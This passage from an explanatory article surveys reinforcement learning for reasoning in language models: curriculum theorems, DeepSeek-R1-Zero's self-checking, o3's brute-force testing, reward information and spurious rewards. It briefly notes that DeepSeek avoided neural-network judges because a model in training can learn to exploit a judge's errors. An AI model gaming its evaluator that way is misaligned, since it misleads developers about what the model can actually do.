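A jump from node 3 straight to node 5 always succeeds, but most other jumps do worse than a forward step. From every starting node, the model succeeds more often after a forward step than after the other first steps taken together, so the average REINFORCE update raises α. The difference is largest next to the end of the chain. Because the same α applies at every node, what the model learns from starting at node 1 also improves its moves at node 3. A higher α also makes the rest of the route more reliable, so a forward first step from far away leads to success more often. Once α reaches 8, the model succeeds in 98.8% of attempts from node 3.

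The theorem makes two assumptions about the starting model. On its first step, the model must be more likely to move forward than back by some fixed margin, however small. This bias represents what a base model might have learned in pretraining. The model must also have a non-negligible probability of switching chains. Otherwise, it might already be close to solving the task, either by the direct route or by wandering, and training would not favour one strategy over the other.

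### Why the short instances matter

In the table, the model's advantage over guessing is 15 percentage points with one link to go, 8 with two and 4 with three. The advantage roughly halves with each additional link, which is why the condition on the training data is needed.

Let n be the number of nodes in each chain, and suppose that a fraction c of the training instances start within some constant distance of the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that after a training time of at most order

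n² / (c ε²)

every step is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds from any starting node, including those further from the end than any in the training data. Doubling the length of the chains multiplies the bound by four. For a long route, ε also has to be small, since a model that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the bound grows as n⁴, which is still polynomial. The theorem also requires all the other training instances to start far from the end, with none at intermediate distances. Ran-Milo and colleagues think that this is a by-product of their method of proof, because experiments with intermediate instances succeed too.

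By contrast, the model barely changes, even over exponentially long training, if every training instance starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, such as a tenth of its length. Up to a training time of ε²e^(κn), where κ is a positive constant that does not depend on n, the original and trained models' probabilities for any set of rollouts differ by less than ε.

Such a model still finishes at the right end, and is rewarded, about half the time. But after many unreliable steps, the outcome barely depends on whether any one of them was good. By the rule of thumb from Pong, detecting the 10-point difference that the first step makes at node 3 takes about 180 trials of each option. A difference of 0.01 points would take 200 million. The theorem uses exact average gradients, which have no sampling noise, but the gradient is still exponentially small, and in practice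 the noise would be much larger than the gradient.

### From the simplified model to language models

The network in the proof has only three adjustable numbers, so training can only make it better or worse at stepping forward, stepping back and jumping. It cannot memorise instances or discover a shortcut, and it has no further layers to build more complicated features. Its fixed output weights already encode which nodes each link joins, and a mask lets it write only nodes, and never the same node twice in a row. Training follows exact averages in infinitely small steps. A language model differs in all these respects, so the proof doesn't show that one would behave the same way.

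Ran-Milo and colleagues tested some of these simplifications by training one-layer networks with ordinary REINFORCE from weights close to zero. The networks also had to learn the output weights that the proof holds fixed. They reached 100% accuracy on chains of 4 and 8 nodes and 99.3% on chains of 12. They took the direct route in 100% of test instances on chains of 4 nodes, 99.3% on chains of 8 and 94.2% on chains of 12. Another network trained on chains of 12 nodes, but only from starting points at most four links from the end. It solved every test instance, up to the maximum distance of 11 links, and always took the direct route. It did better than the network trained at all distances.

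The team also trained two general-purpose language models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on a related task. Each problem has 15 variables with values of 0 or 1. Shuffled equations define most variables in terms of one or two others, and the model must find the value of one variable. A problem's depth is the length of the longest path of dependencies leading to the answer. The team used GRPO, rewarded correct final answers in the required format, and gave no instructions on how to reason. The table shows accuracy on new problems of depth 14.

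| Depth of training problems | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

The answer is always 0 or 1, and the models that practised only on the hardest problems did about as well as guessing at random. Those that never trained beyond depth 9 solved over 90%. Mixed training sets are also more varied, which might have helped by itself, so the team compared sets with the same number of difficulty levels. Qwen reached 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but 52.9% after training on 13, 14 and 15.

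In the language-model experiments, however, training on only very simple problems did not carry over to the hardest ones. Which problems count as easy also depends on what the model can already do. A small transformer first learned from worked solutions to arithmetic problems with up to about 10 operations, and was then trained with reinforcement learning to prepare it for problems with 20. Its pass@128 on the hardest problems was 84.8% when the reinforcement learning used problems with 10 to 20 operations, and 43.2% when it used only problems with 20. The 10-operation problems were easy for this model, though they would have been hard for an untrained network.

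On a version of the equations task with a single chain of dependencies, another language model classified 100 correct solutions by the trained Qwen. It labelled 98 as tracing the dependencies back from the target to a known value and then calculating forwards. Qwen's pretraining text presumably included this method, so the result is better evidence that training selects an efficient procedure than that it creates a new one.

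### How easy problems prepare a model for hard ones

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied how progress spreads from easy problems to harder ones. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common name for training on answers that a program can check. In their task, the model receives a starting state and L operations to apply in order, like a series of turns on a puzzle cube. It can already apply any single operation almost perfectly, but its attention has to learn which operation comes next. The model is rewarded only for reaching the correct final state.

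Let Δ be the probability of the correct step minus the probability of an arbitrary wrong one. Once the model has begun to tell the operations apart, its success rate on problems with L steps is approximately Δᴸ, apart from a small allowance for lucky guesses. The strength of the update that improves its attention is proportional to

Δᴸ (1 − Δ)

The table gives the approximate success rate Δᴸ for three lengths.

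| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 17% | 0.5% | 0.00001% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 0.97 | 86% | 63% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 64% |

As Δ rises from 0.70 to 0.90, the model becomes much better at the skill the 45-step problems require, but its success rate on them stays below 1%, so that curve alone doesn't reveal the improvement. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the shorter problems, and it carries over because all lengths share the same attention weights. Huang and colleagues call this an *implicit curriculum*, since the model progresses from easy to hard although nobody has put the problems in order. In the earlier two-strategy example, by contrast, a rare strategy had to leave its plateau through its own occasional successes.

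(The table simplifies by using one value of Δ for every length. With the same weights, Δ is in fact lower for longer problems, because more operations compete for attention.)

As the model masters the short problems, 1 − Δ approaches zero and their updates fade. If the next problems are only two or three times as long, the model begins to earn rewards on them before those updates fade, and progress continues smoothly. If they are much longer, the model has to become almost perfect on the short ones first, and the last improvements are slow. Huang and colleagues proved that large gaps in difficulty produce long plateaus followed by rapid rises.

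The experiments are consistent with this. A small network trained only on 5-step problems learned them quickly, while networks trained only on 15-step or 45-step problems hardly improved. With a mixture of 5, 15 and 45 steps, the network improved first on the 5-step problems, then on the 15-step ones, then on the 45-step ones. With a mixture of 5 and 35 steps, the success rate on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout training.

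The team found a similar pattern when language models learned to multiply whole numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 updates when it trained only on five-digit numbers. When the training set mixed closely spaced lengths, the model learned to multiply progressively longer numbers, but when the lengths were widely spaced, its accuracy on the hardest ones stayed at zero. Multiplication has so many possible answers that a model without the skill almost never gets a reward by luck. Easier problems help both here and in the path-following task, where lucky successes are common but uninformative.

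Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) generalize this argument in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* and treat the path-following result as one instance. A solution that random attempts almost never complete becomes much easier to find if the model masters its steps one at a time, as with the four-action sequence in the hide-and-seek example. Their theorems give conditions under which such a curriculum reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial in the number of steps.

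Some preliminary evidence also comes from inside language models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares which features grow stronger when a model trains on single problems of different difficulty. A medium problem strengthened features that respond to words such as "substituting" and "simplifying". A hard one strengthened features that respond to connectives such as "therefore" and "so", which are less likely to help solve a problem. These are a few selected features, so they can only suggest that the pattern is general.

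In Huang and colleagues' proof, problems are hard only because they are long. A hard math problem may instead require a rare technique, or planning and search, and practice on shorter problems might not teach these.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised training on the same function

Huang and colleagues also proved that supervised training with correct intermediate steps can learn sequences too long for their outcome-only training to start on. In *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined what causes such differences. In their tasks, the input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the answer depends on a hidden subset of them. For parity, the answer is the product of the values in the subset. A one-layer transformer can calculate this product by multiplying pairs of values, writing down the results, multiplying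 those in pairs, and so on, but it has to learn which positions to combine.

Suppose the hidden subset has four values, the product of the first pair is +1 and the product of the second is −1, so the correct answer is −1. Now suppose the model wrongly writes −1 for the first pair and correctly writes −1 for the second. Lyu and colleagues' process reward scores the last step according to what the model wrote, so it rewards (−1) × (−1) = +1. The model can learn the last step even when an earlier one is wrong, so it learns all the steps at the same time. In the idealised setting of the theorem, a single large update is enough.

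Supervised training usually gives the model the correct earlier steps and asks for the next one, which is called *teacher forcing*. This too lets the model learn all the steps at once. Without teacher forcing, the model works from its own earlier steps, while the labels still come from the correct solution. In the example, the label for the last step would be −1, even though the two numbers the model is working from multiply to +1. Labels for later steps become useful only when the earlier steps are right, so the model learns one step per update. Reinforcement learning can also proceed one step at a time if its process rewards use those fixed labels. Whether the model learns the steps together or one by one thus depends on whether the feedback on a step fits the text the model is working from. Lyu and colleagues recommend that experiments comparing supervised training with reinforcement learning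 control for this.

Their proofs rely on a mask that shows the network which tokens belong to the preceding step. They also cover only functions that break down into repeated operations on pairs, namely parity, AND and OR.

Rewarding only the final answer works badly for parity. With d inputs there are 2ᵈ possible subsets, and the correct answers for any two of them agree on exactly half of the inputs. Lyu and colleagues showed that the part of the gradient that depends on which subset is correct has an average squared size of at most M/2ᵈ, where M limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 30 inputs, that is about a billionth of M, so the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct. Random inputs to a fixed parity function include no short instances to start from. Bu and colleagues' framework offers a way around this by starting with the parity of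 a small part of the subset and adding one position at a time.

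## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI o3: learning to check one's own work

The models in the path-following experiments earned more reward by making fewer mistakes. A model can also get more answers right by noticing its mistakes and fixing them. Someone who has solved an equation can check the answer by putting it back into the equation, and a programmer can check a program by running it on a case small enough to work out by hand. The language models DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o3 picked up habits of this kind during reinforcement learning, the first on mathematics problems and the second in programming contests. Both developers say the habits came out of the training without anyone building them in.

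### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1-Zero and described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that uses 37 billion of them for each token. The base model had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mostly in Chinese and English. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that stage.

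A base model continues text and does not necessarily answer questions, so the team placed each problem in a short template. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks about a problem and then answers it, with tags to separate the reasoning from the answer. The team left out any instruction to check the work or use a particular method because they wanted to see what the model would do without such hints.

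The reward had two parts. The accuracy reward came from a program that compared the final answer with a known one or ran the model's code on test cases. The format reward was for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The team did not use a neural network as a judge, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's errors. It also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to grade automatically.

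The team trained the model with GRPO for 10,400 steps, using 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step. This comes to about 5.3 million attempts, far fewer than the hide-and-seek agents needed when they started from random weights.

The team tracked progress on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps. R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the version of the paper published in Nature. The first preprint gave the final accuracy as 71.0%. It is unclear why this figure changed, since both versions give the same scores on MATH-500, another set of competition problems, and on two programming benchmarks.

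The AIME took place before the base model's training data ended in July 2024. The team removed text that overlapped with test questions but acknowledges that paraphrases could have remained. But R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after the data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of its success.

Progress also depended on the difficulty of the problems. Accuracy on the three easiest of the five MATH levels soon reached 90–95%, while accuracy on the hardest level took longer to rise from about 55% to about 90%. This resembles the implicit curriculum in Huang and colleagues' experiments, although the base model could already solve more than half of the hardest problems.

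### Longer responses and the "aha moment"

As training went on, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The team also counted how often the model used ten words that may signal reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

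These counts are a rough measure of self-correction. The list includes "but" and "however", which turn up in any argument, and longer responses contain more of every word. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model's and R1-Zero's answers to 500 MATH problems. Correct responses averaged 621 characters before training and 4,965 after it. The word counts come from different responses, but if those also grew eightfold while reflective words increased only five- to sevenfold, the words may not have become more frequent relative to length.

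The sudden rise of "wait" may also have an outside cause. The first preprint described the growth in response length as an intrinsic development, not the result of external adjustments. The later version, however, reports that the team doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, and that both length and accuracy jumped. A model with more room has more opportunity to reconsider, so the timing of the rise is weak evidence of a sudden discovery.

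The preprint's most famous example comes from a partly trained version of R1-Zero. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides twice and arrives at a fourth-degree equation. It then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and goes back to the start. The team called this an aha moment for the researchers as well. In the published excerpt, though, the model begins its second attempt by squaring both sides again, and the excerpt ends before it reaches an answer.

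According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the DeepSeek team toned down its descriptions of the model in human terms in response to peer review. In the revised conclusion, the team says only that self-verification and reflection "appeared to emerge organically".

### Why checking spreads when only answers count

A simple calculation shows how an update that ignores everything except the answer can still encourage checking. Suppose that when the model checks its answer, it repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. On problems that it would otherwise solve 40% of the time, checking raises the success rate to

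0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.50

Responses that include a check therefore earn more reward on average than those that don't, and the update makes the words that begin a check more likely. The advantage of checking here is 10 percentage points, compared with 70 for strategy A in the earlier two-strategy example, so checking takes seven times as long to become common from the same starting frequency.

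The advantage of checking can grow during training, because the update reinforces the text of successful checks as well as the decision to check. If the model learns to correct half of its wrong answers while still making 5% of its right answers wrong, the gain on these problems rises from 10 to 28 percentage points.

Whether a check helps also depends on the difficulty of the problem. The table keeps the original rates of 20% and 5%.

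| Success rate without a check | Success rate with a check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 91% |

When a model is nearly always right, checking can fix only a few errors and could turn many correct answers into wrong ones. If the network can tell hard problems from easy ones, training should teach it to check mainly on the hard ones. Guo and colleagues report that R1, the successor to R1-Zero, does use fewer tokens on simple problems, though it still sometimes reasons for too long.

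Checks are especially useful in long solutions. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If it also checks every step and fixes nine errors out of ten, its chance of finishing with no uncorrected errors rises to 90%. The response might be twice as long, but the accuracy reward does not depend on length if the answer comes before the limit. In the path-following task, where extra steps only added risk, the same kind of update favoured short responses.

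The update reinforces useful checks but doesn't remove useless ones. If the model writes "let me verify this" and then just repeats its answer, the phrase can persist, like the moves in Pong that made no difference to the score. Training with this reward also left R1-Zero's chains of thought hard to follow, and they sometimes mix languages. When the team rewarded another model for sticking to one language, that model's mathematics scores stayed about the same and its coding scores fell slightly.

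Imitating published solutions might have taught the model less about checking. The supplement to the Nature paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* points out that people often leave reflection and verification out of the answers they write for models to copy. Textbook proofs, similarly, usually omit failed approaches. Because the team let the model make its own attempts, it could keep the steps that people tend to leave out.

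Once R1-Zero had learned to check its own work, another model could pick up the habit with much less training. The team filtered R1-Zero's solutions for correct answers and readable text, and people and another language model then rewrote them in a more natural style. Fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand of these examples produced the first version of R1, which scored 59.0% on the AIME before any reinforcement learning of its own. The rewriting also explains some of R1's human manner. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I", and the team warns that this vivid style mainly reflects their design choices.

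### Self-correction in the base model

"Emergence" is a misleading word if the model already corrected itself before reinforcement learning. Earlier critics had found signs of self-correction in the smaller base models that other groups used to imitate R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues ran the same test on DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained.

They gave six base models 500 MATH problems and collected eight responses to each. A response counted as self-reflection if it contained one of 15 phrases, such as "recheck" or "think again", and another language model agreed that it was reconsidering its work. The second test rules out false matches such as "increase k and check again", which is just an instruction in a search. Nearly all the base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, reflected on their work in some responses. On a question about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote,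 "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows.

The base model had presumably read many discussions of mathematics and code in which people corrected themselves. DeepSeek says in its supplement that the pretraining text contained a great deal of reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. (The team did not add such answers deliberately, and the data end before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.) DeepSeek also says this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Its critics largely agree with this later account on that point.

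R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model, but how much the reflection helps is less certain. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight attempts. On nearly half of these questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

This is weaker evidence against checking than it seems, because a model may reflect precisely when its solution is going badly. Suppose that smooth solutions succeed 80% of the time, and that solutions that run into trouble succeed 20% of the time without a check and 50% with one. If the model checks whenever it is in trouble and at no other time, responses with checks will succeed less often than the others, 50% against 80%, even though checking more than doubled their chances. A fair test would compare how the same unfinished solutions turn out with and without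 a check. Liu and colleagues' comparison does show that reflective language doesn't guarantee a right answer.

### How GRPO can make wrong answers longer

Liu and colleagues also argue that part of the growth in length comes from a flaw in GRPO. In the formula they examined, the algorithm divides each rollout's contribution by its length in tokens. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens therefore gets a quarter of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets.

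Suppose a solution has gone wrong beyond repair after 1,000 tokens. The model can give its wrong answer at once or ramble for another 3,000 tokens first. Both endings get the same negative advantage, but dividing by length makes the push against the short one four times as strong, so rambling becomes more common. Without the division, the two pushes would cancel on average, because the probabilities of the two endings must add up to one. Among right answers, the bias favours shorter ones.

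To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), their version that omits the divisions by length and by σ. Responses became longer with both algorithms as the reward rose. With ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and produced much shorter wrong answers, with comparable accuracy on the test problems. A larger model, a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical pretraining, showed a similar difference in length.

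Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source versions of PPO they inspected, even though it isn't part of the PPO formula. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. Other details can limit response length. According to DeepSeek's supplement, PPO usually applies a small penalty at every token for departing from a reference model, and these penalties add up, so longer responses receive a larger total penalty. GRPO handles this penalty separately from the reward.

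The experiments on small models don't establish how much the bias affected R1-Zero. The GRPO formula printed in DeepSeek's own paper contains no division by length, and Liu and colleagues did not retrain R1-Zero without such a division. They did measure the length of its responses. Wrong answers grew from 1,039 characters to 8,206 and right ones from 621 to 4,965, so both became about eight times as long. If the bias had caused most of the growth, wrong answers should have grown by a larger factor. This comparison is imperfect, since R1-Zero's remaining errors are probably on harder problems and the figures leave out responses that hit the length limit.

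The bias seems to affect length more than accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers alone with training on wrong answers alone, and found the same trends in performance when it used the corrected algorithm.

A more modest version of DeepSeek's claim survives these criticisms. The base model sometimes corrected itself before training, and a program that graded answers and format was enough to make it do so more frequently on problems where self-correction often helps. Responses grew longer as reward rose, even when Liu and colleagues removed the bias. R1-Zero correctly answered most of the MATH problems that its base model had got wrong.

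### From hand-built selection to learned habits

R1-Zero could check its work only by writing more text, and a model that misreads a problem may misread it again when it checks. OpenAI's reasoning models can also run code, which gives them a more independent test. OpenAI described their progress in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first of these models, o1, to reason at length before answering and to use a tool for writing and running programs. OpenAI then trained it further on programming problems to produce o1-ioi, which entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for high-school students. Each problem has separately scored subtasks, and a contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

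OpenAI's engineers surrounded o1-ioi with an elaborate procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. They split every problem into its subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs for each one.
2. They had the model write programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the rules of the problem. They kept 256 inputs per subtask that passed at least 75% of these checks.
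3. They ran all the candidate programs on these inputs and grouped together those that gave identical outputs.
4. They ranked the groups with a learned scoring function and with penalties for failed tests. They had tuned the weights of the penalties on problems from earlier years.
5. They submitted the best programs from the best groups, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

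In the live contest this system scored 213 points out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI lifted the submission limit and submitted all 10,000 programs per problem, the score was 362, just above the gold medal threshold. The model could therefore write better programs than the procedure selected, and much of the difficulty was in recognising them.

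For o3, OpenAI put more computation into reinforcement learning and dropped most of this machinery. It compared the models by simulating contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming website, that were held after the models' training data ended. Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
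| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi without selection | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| Early version of o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The selection procedure added about 400 points to o1-ioi's rating, 285 of them from its simplest step, which discards programs that fail the sample tests. Without the procedure, the early o3 still scored 510 points higher than o1-ioi did with it. Under the usual rating formula, a competitor rated 510 points higher finishes ahead about 95% of the time.

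A later version of o3 scored 396 on the IOI problems with the normal limit of 50 submissions. OpenAI still sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. This selection rule requires no knowledge of programming, but people chose it. Developers in 2026 still run leading models inside software they designed, which may control, for example, what information remains available to the model during a long task.

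### The slow program that tests the fast one

OpenAI attributes part of o3's success to the ways the model checks its own programs. According to the paper, when a solution is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second program that solves the problem by brute force, trying every possibility. This program is too slow for the contest's large inputs, but it is short and easy to get right. The model runs both programs on small inputs and compares their outputs.

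In OpenAI's example, the model's test generates random strings of up to four letters, each an "a" or a "b", and compares the outputs of the fast and slow programs in up to 30 cases. If the outputs differ, the test prints the input. Here the outputs match, so the test reports a pass.

Thirty comparisons can be strong evidence. If a bug affects one small input in five, the chance that 30 random inputs all miss it is about 1 in 800. If the bug affects one in twenty, the test misses it about a fifth of the time, so the model would need more cases. The comparison can't reveal a bug that appears only on large inputs, or a mistake that both programs share, such as a misreading of the problem.

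A pass-or-fail reward makes checking worthwhile because a program that fails even one test gets no reward. A program that gives the right output on 99% of inputs fails a suite of 200 independent tests 87% of the time, so fixing its bug raises the average reward from 0.13 to 1. If the reward were the share of tests passed, the same fix would raise the average only from 0.99 to 1.

Now suppose that the model's fast program is right half the time, that the comparison exposes 90% of the wrong programs, and that the model manages to fix half of those it exposes. The success rate rises from 50% to

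0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 72.5%

Rollouts that include a brute-force test then have a 22.5-point edge, and the update makes such tests more common. The habit can also spread easily between problems, because writing the obvious slow solution and comparing outputs applies to contest problems on very different subjects.

The o1-ioi engineers had used a related idea. Their procedure ran outside the model and grouped thousands of finished programs by their outputs on generated inputs. o3 compares outputs within a single attempt, so it can use a mismatch to fix its program. OpenAI describes o3's test as a partial version of the engineers' hand-designed strategy.

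OpenAI says these strategies emerged from reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't check this the way Liu and colleagues checked DeepSeek's claim. The company has not released o3's base model or disclosed its training data, and it did not report how often the model wrote brute-force tests before and after training. The move from o1-ioi to o3 may also have involved changes other than more reinforcement learning, so the 510-point gain does not measure how much writing these tests helped.

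The method was not new either. Competitive programmers call it stress testing and explain it in public tutorials, which were very likely in the web text used to train o3. For o3, "never shown" can mean at most that nobody demonstrated the method during reinforcement learning, and the only evidence for that is OpenAI's own account.

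## Countdown and random rewards: what the base model contributes

A score doesn't show a model a better method. When o3 solved a problem after testing its program against a slow one, the training update made such attempts more likely, but o3 first had to be able to write the test. To study how much the starting model contributes, researchers have given different models the same training and have also tried rewarding answers at random.

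### How much information a score carries

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information if both answers were equally likely, and less if one of them was expected. For a model that succeeds with probability p, a right-or-wrong result carries an average of

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
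| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |

When one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the success carries about 10 bits of information because it is so unexpected, but each of the 999 failures carries almost none.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, applies this reasoning to policy gradients. The direction that makes a rollout more probable depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so information about which answers are right can reach the weights only through the advantage. When attempts are scored only as right or wrong, the advantage carries at most about one bit of information per attempt. This limit may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as methods that also train the model to predict its environment.

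R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts therefore supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of one novel. Thinking Machines puts the information in typical training text at around one bit per token, which would make the base model's 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text almost three million times as informative as the scores. (Both figures are upper limits on what the model could have absorbed.)

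This comparison doesn't prove that R1-Zero learned nothing new, because a novel's worth of information could describe a complicated method. The Pong network started from random weights and learned a whole strategy from about 200,000 scores, although the screens also gave it information about the game. But scores are much better for choosing between methods than for specifying one. Picking one of a thousand methods that a model already uses takes about 10 bits, while specifying an unfamiliar 500-token solution takes about 500 bits, even for a model that already predicts ordinary text well.

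If the scores carry so little information, training should not need to change much of the network. Schulman and colleagues tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. The smallest LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-weight model, has about 3 million trainable numbers. The team trained it on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the scores provided at most 320,000 bits of information. It learned as well as a model with every weight trainable.

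*TinyLoRA*, a method from Meta's research laboratory, trained only 13 numbers in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and brought the model to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Even at 32 bits each, 13 numbers hold only 416 bits, which is far too little to describe how to do arithmetic, so they can only adjust how the model uses abilities it already has. But GSM8K is easy for a model of this kind, so the result doesn't show that 13 numbers would be enough for a harder skill.

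### Two models learn Countdown

If training mostly selects from what a model already does, two models that start with different behaviors should respond differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The puzzle requires search but almost no mathematical knowledge.

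The team trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are about the same size, with PPO for 250 steps. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, with a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. Both models began with similarly low scores. At around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy rose. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached about 30%.

To find out why, the team had another language model count how often four habits appeared in the models' responses. The examples in the table refer to the puzzle above.

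| Behaviour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a result | "30 + 25 + 3 + 4 is 62, not 32" |
| Backtracking | Dropping an approach that fails | "Adding gives too much, so try 30 − 25" |
| Subgoal setting | Choosing an intermediate target | "First make 8 from 30, 25 and 3" |
| Backward chaining | Working back from the target | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8" |

Before training, Qwen's responses showed all four behaviors more often than Llama's did, and more often than those of Llama-3.1-70B, which has over twenty times as many weights but seldom backtracked. As Qwen improved, it verified and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either throughout training. Later, Qwen often stopped commenting on its failures and tried one combination after another until it found the right one.

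Since the two models differ in many other ways, this comparison can't establish that the habits caused the difference. Gandhi and colleagues therefore taught Llama the habits before reinforcement learning began. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write Countdown solutions that showed particular habits, and fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of them. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama did about as well as Qwen.

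The extra length of these solutions did not produce the improvement on its own. When the team fine-tuned Llama on equally long responses filled with placeholder tokens, the model later reached only 30–35%. Fine-tuning Llama on empty chains of thought gave about the same result. The same fine-tuning made Qwen worse, because Qwen stopped using the habits it already had.

Llama also improved just as much when every example it had studied ended in a wrong answer. A failed solution can still show how to try a combination, compare it with the target and move on to another. So fine-tuning taught the model how to search, and reinforcement learning then helped it search well by favouring the attempts that succeeded.

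When the model was first fine-tuned on solutions containing all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when the team paired them with backtracking alone. All five sets built around particular behaviours included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether verification would have been enough without it.

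Examples of Countdown solutions come close to teaching the task, so the team also tried to change Llama's behaviour with more general text. Backtracking and verification were uncommon even in large collections of mathematical web pages. The team selected pages that contained the four behaviours, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued pretraining Llama on 8.3 million tokens of this text. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, this Llama matched Qwen. A control model trained on the same amount of rewritten text with few of the behaviours improved only a little.

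This is good evidence that the habits make a difference, although it comes from two small models and one puzzle. The original Llama might still have acquired them from rewards with more than 250 steps, since rare strategies take longer to emerge. *SkillFactory* describes a way to provide such habits without a stronger model as the teacher. The method rearranges the model's own samples into examples of skills such as verification and retrying, then fine-tunes the model on them before reinforcement learning.

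### Random rewards that raised test scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a coin toss, which carries no information about whether an answer is right, could replace a real reward for some models. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and five kinds of reward. (A different group, also cited as Shao and colleagues, introduced GRPO.) Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

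| What earned a reward of 1 | Change in MATH-500 accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | +13.8 |

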